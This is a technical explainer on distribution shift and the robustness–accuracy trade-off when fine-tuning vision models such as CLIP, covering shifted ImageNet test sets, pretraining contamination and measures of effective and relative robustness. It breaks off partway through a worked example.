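# Robustness to distribution shift and the robustness–accuracy trade-off in fine-tuned vision models

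## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and the two meanings of robustness

Fine-tuning is the continued training of an existing neural network on new data, usually for a narrower purpose. It is standard practice in image classification, where a network assigns each picture to one class on a fixed list. Few organisations have enough labelled pictures to train a large network from scratch, so they take one that others have trained on millions of pictures and adjust it with their own. The adjusted network usually classifies new pictures like those it was fine-tuned on more accurately than before, but it can do worse on pictures of the same objects that look different, such as drawings instead of photographs. Researchers call this the robustness–accuracy trade-off. They use the same name for a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to deliberate attack, for which the evidence is different.

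### Pretraining and the zero-shot classifier

An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final classification layer, which turns the features into one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers in both parts. The long first stage of training is called pretraining.

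In supervised pretraining, the network learns from images that people have labelled. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger edition, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million images in 21,843 classes. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) starts its experiments from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

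Contrastive pretraining needs no class labels, only images with text attached. Its best-known product is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has a second encoder, for text, whose features have the same length as the image features, so that one can measure how similar a picture and a sentence are. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). A batch allows $N \times N$ pairings of an image with a text, of which $N$ are true. Each training step changes the weights so that the true pairs become more similar and the other $N^2 - N$ less so. For image $i$, the quantity that training pushes down (the loss) is

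$$-\log \frac{e^{f_i \cdot g_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_i \cdot g_j/\tau}}$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the features of image $i$ and text $j$, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is a temperature that stretches or compresses the differences between scores. A matching term compares each text with all the images in the batch.

A model with this pretraining can classify pictures for a task it was not trained on. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a banana.", the text encoder turns the sentences into features, and the model predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the picture. The sentence features serve as the final classification layer, so no such layer has to be trained. Such a classifier is called a zero-shot model. The best one that Radford and colleagues built reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained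 on all 1.28 million labelled images. The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. Among pet breeds "boxer" means a dog, but the word alone could also mean an athlete, and adding "a type of pet" to the sentence raised accuracy.

### Three ways to fine-tune

Someone fine-tuning a model has labelled images from their own task and must decide which weights to change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, in both the encoder and the final layer. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a new final layer, which takes little compute. It also shows how much the pretrained features already contain, because the encoder cannot adjust to make up for what pretraining missed. For that reason, Radford and colleagues preferred it for comparing encoders.

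Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies between these two. It keeps the pretrained weights $W_0$ frozen and learns a small correction $\Delta W$, so that a layer with input $x$ computes $W_0 x + \Delta W x$. The common methods, LoRA, adapters and BitFit, differ in where they place the correction and what form it takes. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports that full fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that splits images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, trains 88.4 million weights. The paper's adapter method trains 20.5 million. A variant for very small training sets, tested on a related model with smaller patches, trains only about 60,000.

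### Photographs of bananas and sketches of bananas

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on photographs of fruit and holds some of the photographs out for testing. The share of these that the model classifies correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. The share it classifies correctly among pencil sketches of the same fruit is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The difference between the photographs and the sketches is a distribution shift. The classes stay the same, so a sketched banana still belongs under "banana". As used here, "distribution shift" does not cover fruit that is missing from the class list.

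Radford and colleagues' zero-shot CLIP handles sketches unusually well, but it is still less accurate on them than on photographs. It classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly and 60.2% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes. Networks trained only on ImageNet lost far more accuracy. A ResNet-101, for example, made five times as many mistakes on seven shifted test sets as on the matching ImageNet classes.

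A zero-shot model has never trained on the task's images, so strictly no data are "in distribution" for it. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) therefore avoids the usual terms and refers to a reference distribution and a shifted one. Most later papers still use in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD), defining them relative to the fine-tuning data even when they score the model before tuning. This convention is needed to compare the model before and after tuning.

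Shifts come in several kinds. The mildest is a fresh set of photographs, such as ImageNet-V2, which researchers made by repeating the collection of ImageNet's test images. The style may change from photographs to paintings, sculptures or sketches. Objects may appear from an unusual viewpoint or in an unusual setting, such as a chair lying on its side. The pictures may come from a new place or camera, such as satellite images of another region or pictures from wildlife cameras at a new site. In synthetic corruption, a program adds noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression to existing pictures.

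Only the last of these alters an image after someone has taken it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use this difference to distinguish synthetic shifts, which modify images, from natural shifts, which do not. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts carried over little, and often not at all, to natural ones. Corrupted copies of a test set are therefore a poor substitute for images from a different source, though they are easy to make.

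### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Kim and colleagues report this trade-off for CLIP ViT-B/32. The zero-shot model scored 63.4% on ImageNet and averaged 48.7% on five shifted versions of it. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the first score to 75.9% but lowered the second to 44.2%. Accuracy rose on only one of the five shifted sets, ImageNet-V2, whose pictures most resemble the ImageNet training data.

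Accuracy under distribution shift can fall even when only the final layer is trained. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to a larger CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. They could not say with confidence whether the gain came mainly from patterns specific to ImageNet.

The size and even the sign of the loss depend on how it is measured. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) also tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, but they averaged over three shifted sets instead of five, and their mean rose from 55.6% to 56.0%. The choice of sets explains only part of the disagreement, because Kim and colleagues' figures still fall by two points over the same three sets. The rest must come from how the two groups trained and tested their models.

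Longer training seems to reduce robustness further. In the experiments of *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP models fitted the ID data more closely as training continued but gradually became worse at handling shifted data. This trade-off occurs in ordinary fine-tuning but is not inevitable. Kim and colleagues also tested the method of Wortsman and colleagues, which averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. It reached 76.6% on ImageNet and 52.4% under shift, outperforming the zero-shot model and the ordinarily fine-tuned model on both measures.

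### The attacker's version

An adversarial attack is a search for the small change to a particular picture that does the most damage. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

that is, the alteration $\delta$, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the model's loss $L$ as high as possible. The usual procedure, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond the limit. A common limit is 4/255, which lets the attacker move each colour value of each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. People hardly notice such changes. Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

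A model can be robust to natural distribution shift but not to adversarial attack. Chopra and colleagues measured zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 at 63.35% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 0.00% on adversarial ones. The fine-tuning methods in their comparison that aim to protect OOD accuracy also had zero adversarial accuracy. TeCoA, which trains on adversarial images, raised adversarial accuracy to 24.4%, but its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 52.5%, almost eleven points below the untuned model, and its accuracy on the shifted sets also fell. Chopra and colleagues therefore describe a three-way trade-off between ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and adversarial robustness.

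Li and colleagues tracked both kinds of robustness during fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of everyday objects, full fine-tuning and several parameter-efficient methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Adversarial accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. For natural shift, they used DomainNet, which shows each class in photographs, clip art, quick drawings and other styles. OOD accuracy followed ID accuracy and levelled off, and they concluded that there was no trade-off between the two.

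That conclusion is in tension with the CLIP results, but the starting points probably explain much of the difference. CLIP could classify shifted images before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could damage that ability. Li and colleagues' network had supervised pretraining, but its parameters for the new task were untrained. It could not sort images into the new classes until fine-tuning started, so early training was almost certain to raise its OOD accuracy.

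The word "robust" can be confusing, so readers need to check which test images a claim of robustness is based on. In most of the CLIP literature, "robust fine-tuning" means fine-tuning that preserves accuracy under natural shift. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses the phrase for adversarial attack as well, and takes its title from a 2023 method for natural shift. Chopra and colleagues list ImageNet-A under "natural adversarial" data, although it consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

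### Why it matters to whoever deploys the model

The pictures a model sees in use seldom match its tuning set for long. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists unusual lighting and viewpoints among the conditions under which models with strong in-distribution results may degrade sharply. Whether fine-tuning still improves overall accuracy depends on the share of shifted pictures. In Kim and colleagues' figures, a fine-tuned model gains 12.5 points on ordinary pictures and loses 4.5 on shifted ones, so it is more accurate overall until roughly 74% of the pictures are shifted. If the shifted pictures are all paintings, sculptures and similar renditions, the loss is 12.3 points and the break-even share is about half. A team whose pictures rarely change may reasonably accept the trade-off. The calculation changes if mistakes on unfamiliar pictures are more serious than mistakes on familiar ones.

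Measuring ID accuracy before release does not reveal the loss, because ID accuracy goes up. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), made large differences to accuracy under shift, and that ID accuracy did not show which settings were best. A team with only an ID test set can therefore choose the more fragile of two models without noticing. Robustness to attack is a separate concern, which matters for a filter that people have reason to evade and much less for a camera that counts birds.

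A sensible first step in fine-tuning a model, or judging one that others have tuned, is to choose shifted test sets that resemble the images expected in use and a measure of robustness that does not simply rise with accuracy. With these, one can measure how much robustness was lost in ordinary fine-tuning. If the loss is too large, training fewer weights or limiting how far they move can reduce it, and averaging the weights afterwards can recover more. Once some of the shifted images are available, the model can also be adapted to them. Where attackers are a realistic threat, adversarial testing and training come next. Pruning, which removes weights to make the model smaller and faster, comes last, and the earlier tests then need repeating because pruning changes the model again.

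## Choosing the shifted test sets

Most of the standard shifted test sets date from 2019 to 2021 and are based on ImageNet. They keep some or all of its 1,000 classes but change the images, so an ImageNet classifier can run on them directly. The image counts below come from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The accuracies come from *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They are for a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, that was trained only on ImageNet and scored 79.2% on ImageNet's own test images.

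| Set | Images | Classes | What differs from ImageNet | Accuracy of the ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | a fresh collection of photographs | 66.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 38.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | drawings | 28.0% |
| ObjectNet (classes shared with ImageNet) | 18,574 | 113 | viewpoint, position and background | 33.0% |
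| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 15.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 | noise, blur, weather effects, digital damage | 56.0% |
| DomainNet | about 596,000 | 345 | six styles, with a class list of its own | not measured |

### What each set tests

ImageNet-V2 was meant to contain the same kind of photographs as the original ImageNet test set, but the transformer's accuracy still fell by almost 13 points. Part of the drop on a test set that differs more from ImageNet may therefore come from collecting new images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style, which removes much of the texture and colour that a network trained on photographs relies on. ObjectNet uses photographs but shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

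ImageNet-C is the main synthetic set. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each at five levels of severity. Because the underlying pictures stay the same, researchers can measure how accuracy falls as the corruption gets more severe, which no natural set allows. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are also synthetic, despite their names, because software made them from ImageNet images. The transformer in the table scored 66.2% on the cartoon versions and only 28.0% on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, so a cartoon filter is a poor substitute for pictures that people drew.

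DomainNet has photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, quick drawings and infographics of the same 345 classes, so a team can fine-tune on one style and test on the others. WILDS is a collection of separate tasks in which the shift comes from how the data are collected. One task is to identify the species in wildlife camera pictures (182 classes), and another is to classify the use of a building or piece of land in satellite images (62 classes). In the wildlife task, the training, validation and test sets come from different cameras, so a model must handle sites it has never seen to score well. This is a closer match than any of the ImageNet sets for a team whose own shift is a new place or device.

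### Selection, class lists and averages

ImageNet-A is biased against models that make the same kinds of mistake as the ResNet-50 used to build it. That ResNet-50 scores about zero by construction, because its mistakes define the set. Another model can score higher without being better in general, since two equally accurate models usually fail on partly different pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists two CLIP models of the same size, one from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image–text pairs from the web. The two are within half a point of each other on ImageNet but score 31.4% and 21.6% on ImageNet-A. These scores alone cannot show whether the gap reflects a real difference in robustness or only a difference in how much each model errs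 like a ResNet-50.

Raw scores on sets with different class lists are not comparable. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 69.2% on ImageNet-R and 63.4% on ImageNet, although renditions are hardly easier to recognise than photographs. It had only 200 classes to choose from on ImageNet-R, compared with 1,000 on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000 classes, the same model scored 42.3%. Measuring how much the shift lowers accuracy requires comparing accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, with the model choosing among those 200 in both cases. DomainNet has a similar problem because some of its classes, such as the Great Wall of China, do not exist in ImageNet. ImageNet networks can therefore be tested only on a subset called ImageNet-D. A later, unrelated set of pictures from an image generator is also called ImageNet-D.

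An average over several test sets can hide opposite differences between models. Hwang and colleagues compared two transformers with the same architecture, one pretrained on OpenAI's image–text pairs and one on LAION-2B, a larger public collection, both then trained on ImageNet. Averaged over the five natural sets in the table, the two are within half a point of each other (58.1% and 58.5%). But the model pretrained on OpenAI's data is almost six points better on ImageNet-A, and the LAION-2B model is four and a half points better on ImageNet-Sketch. A team that expects awkward photographs should therefore choose the OpenAI-pretrained model, and a team that expects drawings should choose the LAION-2B one.

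Fine-tuning can also help with some shifts and hurt with others within a single test set. ImageNet-X is ImageNet's validation set with extra labels for properties such as pose, lighting and background. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) used it to compare zero-shot CLIP models with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. The fine-tuned models did better when the object had an unusual pattern or was only partly visible, and worse when it had an unusual texture or filled more of the frame than usual.

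The sets also contain images from outside their named domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,000 images from each by hand. In ImageNet-R they counted 859 clear renditions, 22 ordinary photographs and 119 ambiguous cases. Of 1,000 DomainNet "paintings", 101 were natural images, and of 1,000 images in DomainNet's photographic part, 111 were renditions. A model's accuracy on "paintings" therefore partly reflects its accuracy on photographs. The team released cleaned versions of the sets, but cleaning shrank ImageNet-V2 from 10,000 images to 3,604 and left 74 of the 1,000 classes with no images, so scores on the cleaned and original sets are not comparable.

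### When the model has already seen the shift

ImageNet contains few drawings, so drawings are a shift for a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on images from the internet, where drawings are common. Sketches may therefore be no shift for a model like CLIP, and its good score on ImageNet-Sketch may show only that it trained on similar images. Researchers call this contamination of the pretraining data.

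Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity between images by comparing their CLIP features. They found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the nearest training image was quite different, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-duplicate.

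They then retrained CLIP without the close matches. For each test image $t$ they deleted every LAION picture $x$ for which

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

that is, every picture more similar to the test image than anything in ImageNet's training set. What remained of LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would have reached roughly 14% on the sketches. The team concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance under shift.

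They acknowledged that their rule deleted a sketch of a dog that resembled a test sketch of a dog but left sketches of cats and teapots, from which a model might learn how drawings depict objects. The 2024 study, by a partly overlapping team, removed pictures by style instead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted into a category belonged there. At least 7.9% of LAION's pictures, some 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. At least 6.4% of the data set that the 2023 study had pruned still consisted of renditions.

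The team trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on 57 million clearly natural pictures, and trained the same model on 57 million pictures drawn at random from LAION. On test sets of photographs, the natural-only model averaged 36.9% accuracy and the other 37.6%. On seven sets of renditions, they averaged 22.0% and 40.7%, and on the cleaned rendition sets the gap widened to 17.8% and 39.6%. When the team replaced 13 million of the natural pictures with renditions, accuracy on the cleaned renditions rose to 40.8%. On most of the rendition sets, the natural-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other, and this ratio held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures.

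The swap changed the kind of pictures but not their number, so the result is hard to explain away. The team did not control which objects appeared in each style, so some of the loss could come from objects missing from the natural set, although the near-equal scores on photographs make that an unlikely main cause. The study also used 57 million pictures, far fewer than the 400 million used to train OpenAI's CLIP, though the stable ratio suggests that the finding carries over. The two studies are less opposed than their conclusions, because together they indicate that near-copies of the test images have little effect while exposure to the style has a large one.

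A contaminated test set can still show that a model classifies sketches well, which is all a team that will receive sketches needs to know, but it cannot show that the model handles kinds of image it has never seen. Contamination also affects how to interpret the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. When CLIP gets worse at renditions after fine-tuning on photographs, it may be forgetting what it learned from millions of drawings rather than losing a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as a plausible explanation for the trade-off. If so, a method that protects CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R by keeping the model close to its starting point may not protect its accuracy on a kind of image that was absent from pretraining.

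### Tests built in response

Corruptions have the same problem as drawings. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures much like the test images. Training recipes can also overlap with the test. Hwang and colleagues found that a model pretrained on the larger edition of ImageNet beat the LAION-2B model on ImageNet-C, 66.5% to 63.0%, but lost to it on every other shifted set except ImageNet-A. They attributed its lead on ImageNet-C to its training recipe, which altered brightness and contrast as some of the test corruptions do.

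LAION-C replaces the old corruptions with six that seldom occur on the web: rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, cutting it into bent vertical strips, adding a digital glitch, covering it with geometric shapes, covering it with stickers, and varying its brightness in a checkerboard. Each distortion comes at five strengths, and at the strongest, either people or a standard vision transformer can do no better than guessing. The images fall into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool, with 273 originals per class and about 131,000 distorted images in all.

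Li, Klein and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C really is a shift for web-trained models. They easily found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, and models score much lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images lie in a network's features, is also larger, at about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Low scores alone would be weak evidence, since a distortion can make a test hard by destroying the object. The team therefore fine-tuned a large model on 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so much of the information had survived.

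LAION-C separates models well. Across nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common sets. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory. But LAION-C is of limited use for a deployment decision. Almost no deployed model will receive photographs cut into bent strips, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts seldom carries over to natural ones, so there is little reason to expect a ranking on LAION-C to hold for a new camera.

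Son and colleagues took a different approach, fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, testing it on 33 other data sets and scoring each one's distance from ImageNet. The score averages two measures: how unfamiliar the images look to a network calibrated on ImageNet, and how much probability the images receive for class names outside ImageNet's list. The further a data set was from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped and the more often it hurt, with a correlation of −0.76 between distance and gain over the zero-shot model. The correlation was only −0.10 for the image measure alone and −0.61 for the class-name measure alone. The test therefore mostly picks up a change of classes, which is a different problem from distribution shift as defined here. The 33-set average is not a good measure of risk for a team with a fixed class list.

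To get a model without contamination, they tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it until its features for DomainNet pictures were hard to tell from its features for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general ability. This takes far less compute than retraining, but the forgetting was uneven. Accuracy on DomainNet's quick drawings fell from 12.1% to 0.3%, while accuracy on its sketches fell only from 57.9% to 45.5%. ImageNet accuracy also dropped by more than five points. The resulting model has weaker knowledge of some styles but is not equivalent to a CLIP that never saw them.

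Fine-tuning this weakened model on ImageNet shows again why results should be reported separately for each shifted set. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 41.8% to 58.4%, did not change it on ImageNet-R, and lowered it on ImageNet-A from 18.2% to 15.0%. MIRO, a method meant to preserve pretrained knowledge, raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to 62.7% but cut it on ImageNet-R from 52.7% to 33.2% and on ImageNet-A to 7.3%. Yet its mean accuracy over these three sets and ImageNet-Sketch changed by about one point.

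### A procedure for choosing and using the sets

The team should write down how the deployment images will differ from the fine-tuning images, such as in camera or location, and look for test sets with the same differences. For wildlife cameras at new sites, a set divided by site, as in WILDS, is suitable. If the model is fine-tuned on catalogue pictures but will be used on customers' snapshots, ObjectNet is closer. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are closer to a shift from photographs to illustrations. ImageNet-C suits damage from a bad sensor or heavy compression. A few hundred labelled images from the deployment source are usually worth more than any of these sets, and they are also unlikely to be in the pretraining data if nobody has published them online. One set that is not expected to resemble the deployment images is still worth adding, because it can reveal accuracy losses on other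 kinds of images.

Small test sets can't reliably distinguish models with similar accuracy. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 70% accuracy on 500 images it is about two points, so a one-point difference between two models could easily be sampling noise. Li, Klein and colleagues used 273 originals in each of their 16 classes, 4,368 in all, so that a three-point difference between models would be statistically significant.

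The next step is to divide the shifted images into a validation set for choosing training settings and a test set for reporting accuracy. ID accuracy does not show which settings are best under shift, but choosing them on the shifted test set can inflate the reported score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings and keeps whichever scores highest on the 500 test images. If the errors were independent, the winner would look nearly four points better than it is. Models tuned from the same starting point share many mistakes, which shrinks this effect. But the team has still fitted its choices to that particular shift, so the score no longer measures accuracy under a shift that played no part in the model's development.

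A shifted validation set avoids this, as long as it comes from different sources than the test set. With wildlife cameras, a team would use separate sites for fine-tuning, validation and the final test. Randomly splitting pictures from the same new sites would leave near-identical scenes in the validation and test sets. With public datasets, a team could make its choices on ImageNet-Sketch and report accuracy on ImageNet-R, but the two overlap in style. When the 2023 study removed LAION pictures that resembled ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on ImageNet-R also fell, from 72.9% to 69.4%. A result from this pairing would support a claim about renditions but not one about unusual viewpoints.

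Images from the reported sets should not influence the model through training, the choice of settings or the wording of the class sentences. ObjectNet and ImageNet-C come with restrictions on their use for training, and LAION-C comes with a request not to train or fine-tune on it except for analysis. Researchers who fine-tune on shifted sets to study adaptation have to report results on other sets. The team should run the test set once, after settling every choice, and report each shifted set on its own line, with the number of classes and the ID accuracy on those same classes. If the team changes the model after a disappointing result, that test set has become a validation set, and the next report needs new images.

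## Measuring robustness against accuracy

For each shift, testing a model on the chosen sets gives its ID accuracy and its OOD accuracy. The usual measures of robustness all combine such pairs of accuracies, but two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. A claim that one model is "more robust" than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### The pair, the drop and the change

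Reporting both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy does not settle which of two models is more robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses 5 points under shift while the second loses 14. A team choosing a model to deploy would still want the second, which is more accurate on both kinds of image. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy is therefore a poor measure on its own, since even a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy under shift.

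Relative robustness compares a model with its own earlier self. If $f$ is the starting model and $f'$ is the same model after fine-tuning, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)$$

Teams need relative robustness, $\tau$, first because it shows whether fine-tuning made the model better or worse on shifted images. It ignores ID accuracy, so it cannot show whether a gain under shift is larger than we would expect from any classifier with higher ID accuracy. It also depends on the starting point. A zero-shot model can lose accuracy under shift, while the networks that Li and colleagues fine-tuned were almost certain to gain it because they started with untrained parameters for the new task. Values of $\tau$ are therefore comparable only between methods that start from the same model, and only if that model can already do the task.

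### Effective robustness

Effective robustness compares a model with what other models of the same ID accuracy achieve. Taori and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is a baseline function that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. It usually has the form

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

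with expit as the inverse of logit. The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy gets four pictures right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4 and its logit is about 1.39. This scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to win, and it keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%. Some researchers use the probit scale instead, which replaces the logit with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The two scales have similar shapes, but a slope and intercept fitted on one do not work on the other.

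To find $w$ and $b$, Taori and colleagues ran a linear regression on the transformed accuracies of 78 models trained only on ImageNet, without robustness interventions. A model on the fitted line has $\rho = 0$. When a shifted set had fewer classes than ImageNet, they measured ID accuracy on only the matching ImageNet classes.

A model can gain effective robustness even as its accuracy falls on both ID and shifted data. On video frames scored by the worst prediction among neighbouring frames, models trained on adversarial images had an average effective robustness $\rho$ of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness $\tau$, measured on the ResNet-50 versions, was −8.5 points. They did better than their low ID accuracy would predict, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified those frames more accurately. Taori and colleagues therefore argue that a useful method should have both positive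 effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Few of their models had both, and none had large values of both.

### Why most models fall on a line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well among ordinary models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that it often does. The relationship held on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic pose-estimation task. It also held across architectures, training settings, training-set sizes and training durations. On ImageNet-V2, Taori and colleagues' fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, so ID accuracy accounted for nearly all the variation in OOD accuracy between models. On ObjectNet, $r^2$ was 0.95.

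Most ways of improving a classifier therefore move it along the line without lifting it above. Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also describes effective robustness as unchanged when the training set changes in size but not in the kind of data it contains.

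Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simplified model of Gaussian data. In that model, how closely ID and OOD accuracy track each other depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, meaning how the features vary together.

### Where the line bends or reverses

No single line fits the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy, because a ResNet-50 was used to select ImageNet-A's photographs. Models less accurate than that network on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, Taori and colleagues found that each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They fitted the two ranges separately. With a single line, a model's measured robustness would depend mostly on whether its ImageNet accuracy was above or below the ResNet-50's.

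Some corruptions also break the trend. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations on some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) measured whether each corruption alters an image's broad layout of light and dark (low frequency) or its fine detail (high frequency). ID accuracy was often a strong predictor for low-frequency changes such as brightness, but the linear trend broke down for pixelation and random noise. With certain pruning methods, the correlation on high-frequency corruptions even turned negative, so more accurate models tended to do worse on them. For some corruptions, different architectures also followed different lines, so a baseline fitted on one family of networks can make another family look robust or fragile.

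Poor labels are another cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no information about the class, can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. They prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under such conditions. A plausible intuition is that a network can fit a mislabelled image only by relying on something other than the object, which hurts accuracy once a shift changes the background or the camera. Shortcut features, which are easy to learn and correlate with the class in the training data, can have a similar effect. Label noise is a concern for teams that fine-tune on labels scraped from product listings or file names.

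Fine-tuning a zero-shot model can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy, which produces a negative relationship between the two. A line fitted on networks trained from scratch does not describe how a CLIP model's ID and OOD accuracy change during fine-tuning. The remedy is to plot the baseline models before computing anything and to report how well the line fits. Where the points do not lie near a line, $\rho$ has no clear meaning, leaving only the accuracies and relative robustness to report.

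### A worked example on CLIP ViT-B/32

Kim and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/32 before and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet show how far robustness measurements can diverge. Relative robustness, $\tau$, is the model's accuracy on a shifted test set after fine-tuning minus its accuracy on that set before. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose from 55.9% to 64.7%, so $\tau$ is +8.8 points. On ImageNet-R it fell from 69.3% to 57.0%, so $\tau$ is −12.3 points.

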